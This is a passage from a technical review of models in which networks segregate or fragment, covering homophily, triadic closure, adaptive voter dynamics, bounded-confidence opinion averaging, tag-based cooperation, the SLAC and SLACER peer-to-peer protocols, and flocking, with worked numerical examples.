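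Bramoullé and colleagues looked for this drift in citations among physics papers published between 1985 and 2003. The chance that a citation came from the cited paper's own subfield fell by about 2.5 percentage points between the first citation and the hundredth. It fell in seven of ten subfields, rose in two and did not clearly change in the other.

With a 70% bias and 80% of meetings through contacts, the model that replaces links ends with 83% of them inside groups, while the model that only adds links ends with 56%. The models differ in several ways, but the assumption that matters most is whether agents still favour their own group when choosing among contacts' contacts. In *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) isolated this assumption by removing the preference from closure alone in the link-replacing model. Agents still favoured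 their own group among strangers but accepted friends of friends from either group equally often. Closure then reduced segregation. With the numbers used here, the own-group share settles at 54% instead of 83%. Conversely, Bramoullé and colleagues show that when search in the growing network is also biased, old agents' neighbourhoods generally do not reach the population mix.

Whether closure makes a network more mixed also depends on what it is compared with. In the network where 70% of links stay within groups, linking two randomly chosen agents who share a contact creates a cross-group link about 42% of the time. Only 30% of existing links cross groups, so the new link tends to make the network more mixed. But a link between two random strangers would cross groups half the time, so closure mixes the network less than random linking would. Abebe and colleagues prove both results for large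 random networks with equal groups. They note that random linking is a demanding standard, since agents left to themselves would seldom link without bias.

Evidence is mixed on how choosy people are about friends of friends. Abebe and colleagues cite empirical support for unbiased closure. In *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) fitted several variants to scientific collaboration and citation networks. The variant that fit best had gender preferences in both kinds of meeting. University email records offer another test.

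Bachmann and colleagues simulated networks that grew to 5,000 agents, 20% of them in the minority. Unbiased closure reduced segregation as expected, but biased closure did not increase it. The small minority may explain the difference from Asikainen and colleagues, who had found amplification mainly when groups were similar in size. Other possible explanations are the permanence of links in a growing network and the rule that a newcomer's first link never comes from closure, but nobody has yet separated the effects of these three factors.

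### Newcomers who favour popular agents

Search through contacts has a side effect that Pin and Rogers describe: agents with many links are easier to find, so they gain links faster. Other models build this in directly, as a rule called preferential attachment, in which an agent's chance of receiving a new link is proportional to the number it already has. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, combined it with homophily. The probability that newcomer j links to agent i is

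Πᵢ = hᵢⱼkᵢ / Σₗ hₗⱼkₗ

where kᵢ is the number of links i has. The factor hᵢⱼ equals h if the two share a group and 1 − h if they do not, so 0.5 means indifference. At h = 0.8, a minority newcomer is as likely to choose a majority agent with 40 links as a minority agent with 10, because 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × 10.

Popularity can therefore outweigh a strong preference. When the minority makes up 20% of agents and h = 0.8, averaging the rule over many arrivals gives the minority about 16% of all link ends. Minority newcomers choose one of their own 44% of the time, although they weight their own group four to one. Because minority agents have a smaller share of link ends than of the population, they are less visible to the next arrivals.

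Karimi and colleagues found that minority agents gained links most slowly at around h = 0.8. With full homophily (h = 1), the minority recovers its proportional 20% because it no longer competes with the majority for attention. When agents prefer the other group, the minority gets more than its proportional share, reaching half of all link ends at h = 0. Under moderate homophily, minority agents are also scarce among the best-connected agents, which matters wherever rankings determine who gets noticed. In simulations with one-way links in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, the ranking became fair again when the minority favoured its own members more strongly than the majority favoured its own.

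These networks stay connected as long as h is below 1. If the starting network is connected and each newcomer links to at least one agent already in it, the network remains connected after every arrival. Even at h = 0.99, when nearly all links stay within groups, a few early links connect the two groups, and the rule never removes them. The network splits only at h = 1, and a newcomer who finds nobody of its own group may then remain isolated. A growth model of this kind can show how strongly communities form and who becomes visible, but it can't be used to predict whether a network will fragment, because its rules determine that in advance. The same limit applies when experimenters use this rule to generate test networks for language-model agents.

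### What changes when agents compare many traits

The models so far in this section sort agents by one trait. In *Structural transition in social networks*, Murase, Jo and colleagues (2019) gave each of 50,000 agents F traits, each with one of q possible values assigned at random. Whenever an agent looks for a partner, it picks one of its traits and considers only agents with the same value of that trait. It may meet any of them directly, or it may meet a contact's contact if all three share the value. Meeting through contacts strengthens the links used, and agents follow strong links more often. Links vanish at random at a constant rate.

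With only one trait, the network consists of q separate pieces, since agents with different values can never link. With a few traits, agents form large communities whose members share almost all their traits, and few links run between communities. Beyond a certain number of traits, the network changes quite abruptly to one in which agents belong to several overlapping communities and share only some traits with each contact.

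The transition depends on how many perfect matches an agent can find, on average N/q^F in a population of N agents with F traits and q possible values per trait. With five values per trait, about 80 agents share each combination when there are four traits, and 16 when there are five. In the same model without traits, agents have 47 contacts on average. The transition comes at about four traits, where perfect matches start to run short and agents have to settle for partial ones. In a population five times as large, it would come one trait later.

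Below the turning point, sorting is stronger than scarcity alone would explain. If the chance of a link were proportional to the number of shared traits, linked agents with three traits, each with five possible values, would share 47% of their traits on average. In the simulations they shared nearly all. Two agents who match completely can use their link whichever trait comes up, while a pair that matches on half its traits can use its link only half the time. Links between complete matches therefore strengthen faster, and agents who follow them find more complete matches. When Murase and colleagues switched off either closure or the strengthening of links, the abrupt transition disappeared.

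### Agents who learn whom they resemble

An agent may also need time to find out whether a new contact is similar. *From Acquaintances to Friends* (van der Schaar and Zhang, 2015) models agents with positions on a line who cannot see one another's positions at first. They start with a guess about each other's positions, receive noisy messages from their contacts, and cut a link when the other agent seems further away than they tolerate. Those who stay linked eventually learn each other's true positions. Each agent can keep only a limited number of links and gives priority to the most similar partners.

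Suppose six agents are at positions 0, 0.4, 0.9, 2, 2.5 and 2.9, and each accepts partners less than 1.5 away. If they knew all the positions and had no limit on links, the first three would all link to each other, as would the last three, and one more link would join 0.9 to 2. A limit of two links per agent removes the link between the trios, because the agents at 0.9 and 2 each have two closer partners. The clustering coefficient, here the share of pairs of an agent's contacts that are linked, averaged over all agents, rises from 0.78 to 1, while the network splits in two. Van der Schaar and Zhang describe this pattern for agents with complete information, with local integration rising as global integration falls.

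Agents' mistakes about each other weaken the pattern. Suppose each agent first guesses that everyone else is at 1.45, the average, and after one message moves its estimate halfway to the value the message indicated. If messages scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1, the agent at 0 wrongly cuts its link to the agent at 0.9 about 26% of the time. It can't correct this mistake, because messages stop when the link is cut. An agent that wrongly keeps a contact who is too different discovers the mistake later. Learning errors therefore remove links that both agents would have wanted to keep, and van der Schaar and Zhang find sparser, less clustered networks as a result.

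But a wrongly cut link also frees a place for someone less similar. If the links from 0 to 0.9 and from 2 to 2.9 are wrongly cut, the agents at 0.9 and 2 each have room for one more partner, so they keep their link to each other. The six agents then form a single chain with no triangles, and a message can again travel from one end to the other.

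## Models in which traits and links both change

An agent with a fixed trait can end a disagreement with a contact only by cutting the link. If the trait can change, as opinions, habits and tastes can, the agent can also adopt the contact's view and keep the link. Most of the network ends up in agreement if agents grow alike faster than they cut links, but it breaks into groups that agree only internally if they cut links faster.

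### Copying a contact or replacing it

Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, reduced this race to a single number, φ. Their model, a form of what is now called the adaptive voter model, gives every agent one of many possible opinions and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random agent. If it has no links, do nothing.
2. With probability φ, pick one of its links at random and move the other end to a random agent with the same opinion.
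3. Otherwise, the agent copies the opinion of a random contact.

The process ends when no cross-group links remain. Holme and Newman call this the "consensus state", in which all agents in a connected component share an opinion, but separate components can hold different ones.

The simulation had 3,200 agents with an average of four links and 320 opinions, so about ten agents held each opinion at the start. At φ = 0, links never move, and the final groups are the components of the starting random network, the largest of which contains about 98% of the agents. At φ = 1, opinions never change, and each final group is the ten or so agents who started with the same opinion.

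The outcome switches at φ = 0.458 ± 0.008. Below that value, one community sharing a single opinion contains a sizeable share of all agents, and the rest form many small communities. Above it, every community is small, and the largest one's share of the population shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A small change in agents' behaviour near the threshold can therefore determine whether most of the population ends up in one group. Close to the threshold, communities vary widely in size, and over part of that range a community twice as large is about 11 times as rare. The threshold shifts with the average number of links per agent and the number of agents per opinion.

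### How copying spreads disagreement

Copying settles one disagreement but can create several others. Take an agent with k contacts who disagrees with exactly one of them. If it replaces that contact with a like-minded agent, the number of cross-group links falls by one. If it copies the contact instead, it now disagrees with the other k − 1, so the number rises by k − 2. When the agent replaces with probability p and copies otherwise, the expected change is

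(1 − p)(k − 2) − p

which is zero at

p = (k − 2) / (k − 1)

The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) gives this threshold for a version with two opinions. Above it, cross-group links die out and the network splits into two components, each with one opinion. Below it, copying creates new disagreements as fast as agents remove old ones, so links between agents who disagree keep the two camps connected. The threshold is 2/3 for agents with four contacts and 8/9 for agents with ten, so agents with many contacts must replace them much more quickly for the network to split.

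The formula gives too high a value in practice because it leaves out what happens just after an agent switches opinion. The agent is then surrounded by contacts who hold its old opinion, so the next time it copies someone, it will probably switch back and remove the disagreements it has just created.

### Linking to a like-minded agent or to anyone

How agents choose new partners matters greatly. Durrett, Gleeson and colleagues (2012), in *Graph fission in an evolving voter model*, simulated 100,000 agents with two opinions and an average of four links. At each step, they picked a random link between agents with different opinions. One of the two agents then either copied the other's opinion, with probability 1 − α, or dropped the link and formed a new one, with probability α. The new link went to a random agent with the same opinion in one version of the model ("rewire-to-same") and to a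 random agent from the whole network in the other ("rewire-to-random").

| | Rewire-to-same | Rewire-to-random |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a fast split | α ≈ 0.43 for any initial split of opinions | Depends on the initial split |
| Above the threshold | Minority keeps its initial share | Minority keeps its initial share |
| Below the threshold | Minority almost disappears | Minority shrinks to a certain size, then the network splits |

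At α = 0.5, rewire-to-random runs that started with a minority of 20%, 35% or 50% all ended with a minority of about 12.5%.

These final shares come from chance. An agent is as likely to copy in one direction as in the other, so the number of agents with a given opinion performs a random walk. When replacement is fast, the network splits after roughly N log N steps for N agents, or about a million steps here. In that time, the number typically changes by around 1,000 agents, 1% of the population. When replacement is slow, cross-group links last longer, and the process can run for about N² steps, or ten billion. That is long enough for the minority opinion to die out by chance, even though the majority has no persuasive advantage.

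Whether the minority gets that far depends on how the number of cross-group links falls as it shrinks. For rewire-to-random at α = 0.5, Durrett and colleagues fitted the share of cross-group links as

1.707x(1 − x) − 0.187

where x is the share of agents with one of the opinions. This gives 24% of links at an even split and 9% when the minority is down to 20%. It reaches zero at 12.5%, where the network breaks in two. Under rewire-to-same, the fitted curves have no constant to subtract, so cross-group links run out only when one opinion does.

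Durrett and colleagues call the contrast counterintuitive, since one would expect agents who seek out their own kind to split into two lasting groups more readily. They leave the mechanism open, but counting link ends suggests a partial explanation. With a 10% minority, rewire-to-random turns 45% of the dropped links into links within the majority, 5% into links within the minority, and 50% into new links between the groups. The minority steadily loses contacts and can separate from the majority while it still has many members. Under rewire-to-same, both groups gain the same number of links, so a small minority does not lose contacts in this way.

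Basu and Sly (2015) proved part of this behavior mathematically in *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs*. They studied networks of n agents, each with a number of contacts proportional to n. Agents copy with probability β/n and otherwise replace a contact. Copying has to be this rare because one switch can create a number of disagreements proportional to n. They proved that for small β the network quickly splits into two components with opposing opinions, under both rewiring rules. For large β, the process runs longer and the opinion shares change substantially. They also proved that both opinions keep a positive share of agents under rewire-to-random, but they did not prove that the minority vanishes under rewire-to-same.

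### When changing links does not split the network

Changing partners does not fragment the network if agents do it without regard to opinion. In *The voter model on random regular graphs with random rewiring*, Avena, Baldasso and colleagues (2025) analysed agents who each hold one of two opinions and have at least three links. At random times, two links break and their four ends reconnect at random. In a large network, the opinion shares then follow a standard random process called the Fisher–Wright diffusion, which ends with everyone holding the same opinion. The rate of rewiring affects only how fast this happens.

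A network with fixed traits fragments if agents never drop a like-minded contact or never link to an unlike one. Cárdenas-Sabando and colleagues argue that either extreme also fragments a network when traits change, provided agents rewire often enough. The earlier models in which researchers found fragmentation all involved one of these extremes, even rewire-to-random, in which agents choose new contacts at random but drop only contacts who disagree with them.

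A network can also stay connected without reaching agreement. In *Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model*, Min and San Miguel (2017) let the chance of copying depend nonlinearly on how many of an agent's contacts disagree with it. They found one phase in which the network fragments, one in which it stays connected and agrees, and one in which it stays connected but both opinions persist. The duration of this coexistence grows exponentially with the number of agents, rather than proportionally as in the ordinary voter model, so the disagreement is effectively permanent in a large population.

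### Agents who share some traits but not others

Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of culture makes influence depend on similarity, whereas in voter models any contact can change an agent's mind. Each agent has F features, such as language, religion and musical taste, and each feature takes one of q possible traits. An agent meets a random neighbour and interacts with a probability equal to the share of features on which they match, so two agents with nothing in common never influence each other. If they interact, the agent adopts one of the neighbour's traits that it lacks. With three features, two agents who share a language and a religion but not a taste in music have a two-in-three chance of interacting when they meet, and become identical if they do.

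Axelrod asked why differences survive if contact makes people more alike. In his model, they survive because agents with no traits in common do not influence each other. As an agent becomes identical to some neighbours, it can lose the last trait it shared with others. On a fixed grid of 10,000 agents with ten features, the population converges on one culture when q, the number of possible traits per feature, is below about 60, and breaks into many cultures when q is higher.

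In the original model, neighbours with no traits in common remain neighbours. In *Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups*, Centola, González-Avella and colleagues (2007) let an agent drop such a neighbour and link to a random agent instead.

| Possible traits per feature (q) | Fixed links | Agents drop neighbours with nothing in common |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | One culture | One culture, connected network |
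| 60 to about 1,000 | Many cultures | One culture, connected network |
| About 1,000 to 20,000 | Many cultures | Separate components, each with its own culture |
| Above 20,000 | Many cultures | Many cultures, with more and more agents who change partners endlessly |

When q is between 60 and 1,000, letting agents abandon unlike neighbours makes the population more uniform. On the fixed grid, an agent that has nothing in common with its four neighbours cannot be influenced by them. An agent that can replace its neighbours keeps searching until it finds one that shares a trait with it, which is enough for influence to begin. At q = 1,000, about 1% of random pairs share a trait at the start, so each of the 10,000 agents has about 100 possible partners. At q = 20,000, each has about five, and many searches never succeed.

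Once components have formed, they are very stable. Centola and colleagues tested this by occasionally changing a random trait of a random agent, which they call cultural drift. On a fixed grid, even rare changes eventually destroy diversity, because neighbours from different cultures can come to share a trait by chance and then influence each other again. In the network with changing links, the components survived because no influence could pass between them. A member can link outside its component only after dropping a fellow member, which requires all its features to differ from that member's. Its contacts would normally adopt or reverse each change before the next one came. With ten features and 10,000 agents, Centola and colleagues put the chance of enough changes accumulating to break a link at less than one in 10⁴⁰.

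Influence can also depend on how an agent's contacts relate to one another. Pham, Alexander and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced and fragmented phases in societies with homophily and social balance*, kept the set of links fixed but made each link friendly or hostile. Two connected agents are friends if they agree on more issues than they disagree on. Agents tend to change their opinions to agree more with friends and less with enemies. They also try to balance triangles of connected agents, so that the friend of a friend and the enemy of an enemy are both friends.

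In simulations of 400 agents with 32 contacts each, the population split into friendly clusters that were hostile to one another once agents took account of more than about a fifth of their triangles. This threshold rose with the number of issues agents compared. Pham and colleagues call this split fragmentation, although links still connect the clusters.

### Averaging within a tolerance

Many opinions are matters of degree, such as how high a tax should be. Bounded-confidence models place them on a scale and let agents move gradually, but only towards opinions already close to their own. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, traces the idea to two groups who presented it independently in 2000.

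*Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000) describes a model in which two randomly chosen agents meet at each step. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold, those opinions move closer together; otherwise they stay the same. A high threshold brings everyone to an average opinion, and a low one leaves several clusters of opinion.

In Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (2002), all agents update at the same time, and each adopts the average opinion of everyone within its tolerance, including itself. In effect, two agents are linked whenever their opinions are close enough, so a change of opinion can also change the network without a separate rewiring rule.

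Six agents are enough to show how such a network breaks. They start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on the scale, with a tolerance of 0.24. Each agent can be influenced by its immediate neighbours, so the six form an unbroken chain.

| Update | Lower three agents | Upper three agents | Gap in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2 |
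| 2 | 0.15, 0.233, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.767, 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.192, 0.261, 0.411 | 0.589, 0.739, 0.808 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.288, 0.288, 0.363 | 0.637, 0.712, 0.712 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 0.313, 0.313, 0.313 | 0.687, 0.687, 0.687 | 0.374 |

The agents at the ends move first, because they have neighbours on only one side. The chain stays connected for three updates, and the gap in the middle narrows to 0.178. But by then the lowest agent, at 0.192, is within 0.24 of the agent at 0.411, so the higher agent now includes the lowest in its average. This pulls the higher agent down to 0.363, when it would otherwise have moved up to 0.420. The same happens in mirror image on the other side, so the middle gap widens to 0.274, above the 0.24 limit. After one more update there are two groups of three, near 0.31 and 0.69. They can never reconnect, because averaging cannot move an agent outside the range of the opinions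 being averaged.

With a tolerance of 0.36, the same six agents would all have reached 0.5 by the sixth update. *The Sound of Silence* gives 0.2 as the threshold above which a population always reaches consensus if everyone can meet everyone. But the six agents split at 0.24, so this threshold is unreliable when opinions are thinly spread along the scale.

Agents can also differ in their tolerances. Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, found that a mixture of open-minded and closed-minded agents can reach consensus even when both tolerances are well below the threshold for a uniform population. Open-minded agents can draw closed-minded ones from one cluster towards another. But whole clusters can drift a long way, and the final consensus may lie far from the centre of the scale.

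### Giving more weight to distant opinions

Motsch and Tadmor (2013), in *Heterophilious dynamics enhances consensus*, found that agents reach consensus sooner if they listen most to their more distant contacts, even though similar agents find it easier to agree. They placed 100 agents on a scale from 0 to 10, each with a tolerance of 1, and varied how much weight agents gave to far contacts compared with near ones. Contacts more than about 0.71 away counted as far.

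| Weight of a far contact relative to a near one | Final clusters |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

All four runs began with the same opinions. Repeated runs from random starting points showed the same trend, with the average number of clusters approaching one at a relative weight of 10.

An agent that listens mainly to contacts with similar opinions quickly merges with them and leaves more distant ones behind, whereas giving distant contacts more weight keeps it moving towards those it is about to lose. In the run that reached consensus, agents first gathered into about ten bunches, each roughly 0.7 from the next, which was close enough for neighbouring bunches to keep influencing each other and gradually merge. When agents held opinions on two scales, a relative weight of 10 reduced the final clusters from 17 to 5, so giving distant contacts more weight doesn't guarantee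 consensus.

Motsch and Tadmor also proved that the agents converge on one opinion if the network stays connected and its links never fade below some minimum strength. Without that minimum, a connected network can fail to reach agreement. In an example with five agents, the links never break, but the two agents on each side approach the exact distance from the middle agent at which influence falls to zero, so the five never agree.

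The agents in this model still ignore everyone outside their tolerance, so the result is about how they divide their attention among people they already listen to. It does not show that hearing from someone with radically different views would bring them closer.

### Homophily, novelty and conformity

Most of these studies vary one or two settings at a time. Sayama (2022), in *Social Fragmentation Transitions in Large-Scale Parameter Sweep Simulations of Adaptive Social Networks*, varied five behavioural settings together, over 116,640 runs with 30, 100 or 300 agents. Agents move towards the weighted average opinion of their contacts at a rate c, called conformity, with some random noise. The strength of each link meanwhile changes at the rate

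h(θₕ − D) + a(D′ − θₐ)

where D is the distance between the agent's opinion and its contact's, and D′ is the distance between the contact's opinion and the average the agent hears. Homophily, h, strengthens links to similar agents and weakens links to others. Attention to novelty, a, strengthens links to contacts whose opinions stand out. The numbers θₕ and θₐ set the distances at which each effect changes sign.

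When conformity is weak, the outcome depends mainly on the balance between homophily and novelty. Strong homophily leaves many disconnected groups with different opinions, and strong attention to novelty leaves a well-connected network with similar opinions. The formula shows why. If an agent's own opinion equals the average it hears, D and D′ are the same. With θₕ = θₐ = θ, as in Sayama's illustrated results, the rate becomes

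(a − h)(D − θ)

Links to distant contacts then grow if a is larger than h, and fade if it is smaller.

The wider sweep showed that strong conformity can also keep the network connected, even without attention to novelty, provided homophily is not too strong. Agents' opinions must again converge before their links disappear. For a rough estimate, consider two agents whose opinions start 1 apart, joined by a link of strength 0.5, with θₕ = 0.1 and no attention to novelty. If both move toward the same average opinion, their disagreement shrinks at rate c. Until it falls to 0.1, homophily weakens the link, by a total of about 0.67h/c. The link therefore survives if h is less than about three-quarters of c.

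In this model, conformity tends to hold the network together while homophily tends to break it up, even though both leave linked agents similar.

Sayama's simulated populations had at most 300 agents, all with the same behavioural settings, and nobody has checked the boundaries against data from real networks. Sayama drew the boundaries with a neural network trained on the simulation results, so their positions are approximate.

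### Language-model agents under a fixed rewiring rule

The agents described so far follow formulas, whereas people exchange reasons. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, put formula-driven agents and language-model agents in one network to see how much this difference matters. They took the starting opinions of 50 agents from Reddit comments on gun control or abortion. A formula-driven agent averages its contacts' opinions with its own original one. A language-model agent reads what its contacts wrote and writes a reply, which a separate model places on the same opinion scale. After every round, each agent links to the five others whose current opinions are closest to its own original opinion.

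Clusters of like-minded agents formed in every mixture of language-model and formula-following agents, and from all three kinds of starting network. The clusters were weaker when all agents were language models, with modularity exceeding that of comparable random networks by 0.22, compared with 0.42 when all followed the formula. The variance of opinions was also lower, at 0.30 compared with 0.60. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this convergence to language-model agents giving up their original positions, which the formula penalizes.

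They conclude that the clusters come from the rewiring rule and not from the starting network. This is expected, because the rule discards every old link after each round and always picks the closest opinions. The more informative finding is that, under the same rule, changing how agents respond to each other roughly halved the excess modularity.

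## Simulated swarms and peer-to-peer networks that break apart

Engineers have seen simulated file-sharing networks and flocks of simulated vehicles split in the same way, even though every member followed its rule correctly. There were sensible reasons for the rules, since a computer that deals only with a trusted group is harder to exploit, and a robot can react only to the robots it can sense.

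### Why a designer would restrict agents to their own kind

An agent that helps others pays a cost, so an agent that accepts help and gives none does better. The usual remedies rely on memory of past dealings or on reputation. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents that had neither. Each agent has a tag, which is a visible number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. Every generation has three steps:

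1. Each agent meets three random others and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. A donation costs the donor 0.1 and gives the recipient 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer leaves an offspring with the same tag and tolerance.
3. One offspring in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly altered tolerance, which cannot fall below 0.

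Over 30,000 generations, agents donated in 73.6% of meetings because 75–80% of them usually had nearly the same tag and helped one another.

No such group lasts. If everyone an agent meets belongs to its group, it scores about 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7 per generation. A mutant whose tag is close enough to attract help, but whose tolerance is too low to return it, scores about 3. Its offspring multiply, help each other because they share its tag, and become the next dominant group. Donations drop during each takeover and then recover. Donations are also rare when agents meet too few times or when donating lowers the donor's score too much. The donation rate was 4.3% with two meetings per generation instead of three, and 2.2% when each donation lowered the donor's score by 0.6 instead of 0.1.

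Roberts and Sherratt objected in 2002 that the model forces agents with identical tags to help each other, because tolerance cannot fall below 0. When they allowed tolerance very slightly below 0, so that an agent could refuse even its exact copies, the donation rate dropped to about 1.5%. In their reply, *Does similarity breed cooperation?* (2002), Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod conceded that their agents always donate to others with identical tags. In 2005, Axelrod and a co-author found that tags may not sustain widespread cooperation unless agents start with a bias towards similar others.

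Agents that turn partners away also lose the benefits of interacting with them. Ramazi, Cao and Weissing (2016), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily*, simulated 1,000 agents with ten tags, where every interaction had a positive payoff and a refusal had none. When agents could accept only partners with their own tag or only partners with a different one, homophily took over only if the payoff from same-tag interactions was about seven times as high as from others. When agents could also accept anyone, homophily died out if same-tag interactions had the lower payoff. If they had the higher payoff, one tag took over the whole population, and homophily no longer excluded anybody. Restricting partners therefore makes most sense when some of them would do harm.

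### SLAC: copying the links of whoever does better

Free riders are a real problem in peer-to-peer networks, in which computers (nodes) exchange files or messages without a central server. A link in such a network is just another node's address, so changing partners costs almost nothing. Hales (2004), in *From Selfish Nodes to Cooperative Networks*, adapted the tag idea to this setting by letting a node's list of contacts take the place of its tag. The resulting protocol, SLAC (Selfish Link-based Adaptation for Cooperation), works like this:

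1. A node interacts with random neighbours and records its average payoff.
2. It compares that payoff with the payoff of a random node from the entire population.
3. If the other node did better, it drops all its links, copies the other node's links and behaviour, and adds a link to that node.
4. After copying, it switches its behaviour with probability 0.001. With probability 0.01, it replaces all its links with a single link to a random node.

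No node can have more than 20 links, and a random old link makes way when a new one would exceed the limit.

Hales tested SLAC on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn almost nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.9 and the cooperator earns almost nothing. All nodes began as defectors. Networks of every size reached 99% cooperation, and the larger ones took no longer than the smaller ones.

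A defector does well at first, but its success attracts imitators who link to it and its neighbours. It is soon surrounded by defectors and earns little, while the nodes it exploited leave for better groups. SLAC nodes are free to exploit members of their own group, so this result does not depend on forcing agents to help each other, which Roberts and Sherratt criticized. The result does require groups to form faster than defectors can invade them. Hales made links mutate ten times as often as behaviour because earlier tag models had required roughly that ratio.

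Cooperation also rose in a simulation of file sharing. Each node could process 100 queries per period and divided this capacity between sending its own queries and answering those of others. Its payoff was its number of successful queries, which gave it an incentive to send as many as possible. With random, unchanging behaviour, the average node sent 49 queries and got 20 hits. Under SLAC, nodes sent fewer queries and averaged more than 30 hits.

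Hales mentioned at the end of the paper that the network tended to fragment. Hales and Arteconi (2005) measured this fragmentation in *Friends for Free*. In networks of 2,000 to 64,000 nodes, the largest component stayed at about 150 nodes, or 7.5% of the smallest network and 0.2% of the largest. They called this "extreme tribalism".

This happens because of steps 3 and 4. A node that moves to a better group drops all its old links, so it never connects the group it left to the one it joins. The random link in step 4 doesn't connect groups either, because the node gives up all its other links to get it. Nodes in SLAC have no preference for similar partners. They only compare payoffs, and the members of a group behave alike because they have copied one another.

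### SLACER: keeping a few old links

Hales and Arteconi's protocol, SLACER, changes one number, so a node that copies or mutates drops each old link with probability W = 0.9 instead of dropping them all. A node with ten links keeps one on average, and has a 65% chance of keeping at least one, before it makes room for new links. Some of the links it keeps then lead to another group.

That was enough to hold the network together. At every size tested, almost all nodes belonged to one component, and the great majority of pairs could reach each other through cooperating nodes alone. The network reached high cooperation at most about 40 cycles later than SLAC. Even after Hales and Arteconi replaced half of all nodes with defectors in a single cycle, cooperation and connections recovered within a few cycles.

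Lowering W, which keeps more links, reduced cooperation to about 80% at W = 0.7 and about 60% at W = 0.5. Defectors are punished in tight clusters because their own imitators surround them, and links that blur the boundaries between clusters weaken that punishment. Raising W above 0.9 brought back the isolated groups.

SLACER, however, depends on a second network that must itself stay connected. Each node has to compare itself with a random node from the whole population, and it can't find one through the SLACER network, which might have split. Hales and Arteconi therefore ran a separate protocol called NEWSCAST underneath, in which nodes constantly exchange random contacts. SLACER also assumes that nodes report their payoffs, links and behaviour truthfully, although it is meant to cope with selfish nodes.

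### Flocks that split

Moving agents can lose contact even without a rule for cutting links. A robot with a limited sensing range is linked only to nearby robots, so position acts as the trait that determines which robots connect. As in bounded-confidence averaging, agents that drift too far apart stop influencing each other.

Olfati-Saber (2004), in *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems*, turned three rules from a 1986 computer animation of birds into an equation. The rules were to stay close to neighbours, avoid hitting them and match their velocity. The acceleration of agent i is

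uᵢ = Σⱼ φ(dᵢⱼ) nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − vᵢ)

where both sums run over the agents within range. In the first sum, nᵢⱼ points from agent i towards agent j, and φ pulls them together if their distance dᵢⱼ is above a preferred spacing and pushes them apart if it is below. The second sum brings their velocities v into line, with weights aᵢⱼ that fade to zero at the edge of the range. In a simulation with a spacing of 7 and a range of 8.4, 40 agents that started at random ended up as nine small flocks and three loners, all drifting further apart. Olfati-Saber found this outcome typical for more than about ten agents.

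A split happens when agents leave each other's range before their velocities have converged. Chen (2026), in *Exact Fragmentation and Terminal-Cluster Selection in One-Dimensional Finite-Range Normalized Alignment*, made this race exact for agents on a line that only match velocities, without any pull towards a preferred spacing. Each agent adjusts at rate κ towards the average velocity of its neighbours. If two agents start a distance d apart and the one in front is faster by q, the gap grows towards

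d + q / (2κ)

Two agents lose contact if the gap between them exceeds their range. With an initial gap of 6, an initial speed difference of 4, a range of 10 and κ = 0.6, the gap approaches 9.3, so they stay in contact.

A third agent can break this link. Suppose it travels 6 ahead of the faster agent, at the same speed. The middle agent then averages the velocities of a slow neighbour and a fast one, so it slows less for the agent behind. Chen's formula for chains gives a final gap of 11 between the slow agent and the middle one, which is out of range, so the slow agent is left behind. Keeping all three together takes κ = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for two agents.

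A flock also splits after a sudden turn if its agents move apart before the change of direction spreads through the group. In the simulations of *Threat Evasion and Information Propagation in Cognitive Flocks* (2026), a flock that turned away from a predator was more likely to split if the agents that saw the predator reacted more strongly. Splitting became unavoidable as the flock's speed approached the speed at which a change of direction spreads through it.

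The threshold for fragmentation varies. *Self-Healing Coordination in Cognitive Swarm Agents with Bloch-Type Perceptual Memory* (2026) counts a swarm as fragmented only when its largest component falls below 85% of the agents, so a swarm of 100 that permanently loses 15 members does not qualify.

### Giving every agent the same destination

Olfati-Saber's remedy was to add one more term to each agent's acceleration:

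−c₁(xᵢ − xᵣ) − c₂(vᵢ − vᵣ)

Here xᵢ is the agent's position, and xᵣ and vᵣ are the position and velocity of a moving reference point shared by all agents. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull. Because the pull does not depend on neighbours, an agent with none in range still heads towards the others. In one simulation, 150 agents that began in many separate pieces formed a single flock in under four seconds of simulated time and stayed together. *Agree to Disagree* (2026) also starts 30 agents in separate pieces, and with a navigation term in their rule they merge into one flock after about 90 seconds.

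The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these runs suggest. Olfati-Saber proved that all agents stay within a fixed distance of the flock's centre, but agents can be close to the centre and still out of range of each other. Olfati-Saber only conjectured that the agents end up in one component.

The agents need little communication, because each one can receive the reference point's starting state and law of motion once and then calculate its later states. But the pull toward that point can drive agents into a dead end, for instance when a wall stands between them and the destination. All agents must also share the goal, because a goal known to only some of them can split the group. In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics* (2026), only some of 50 simulated agents knew the preferred direction, and increasing the number of informed agents generally made the group fragment more.

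### Moving only as far as the links allow

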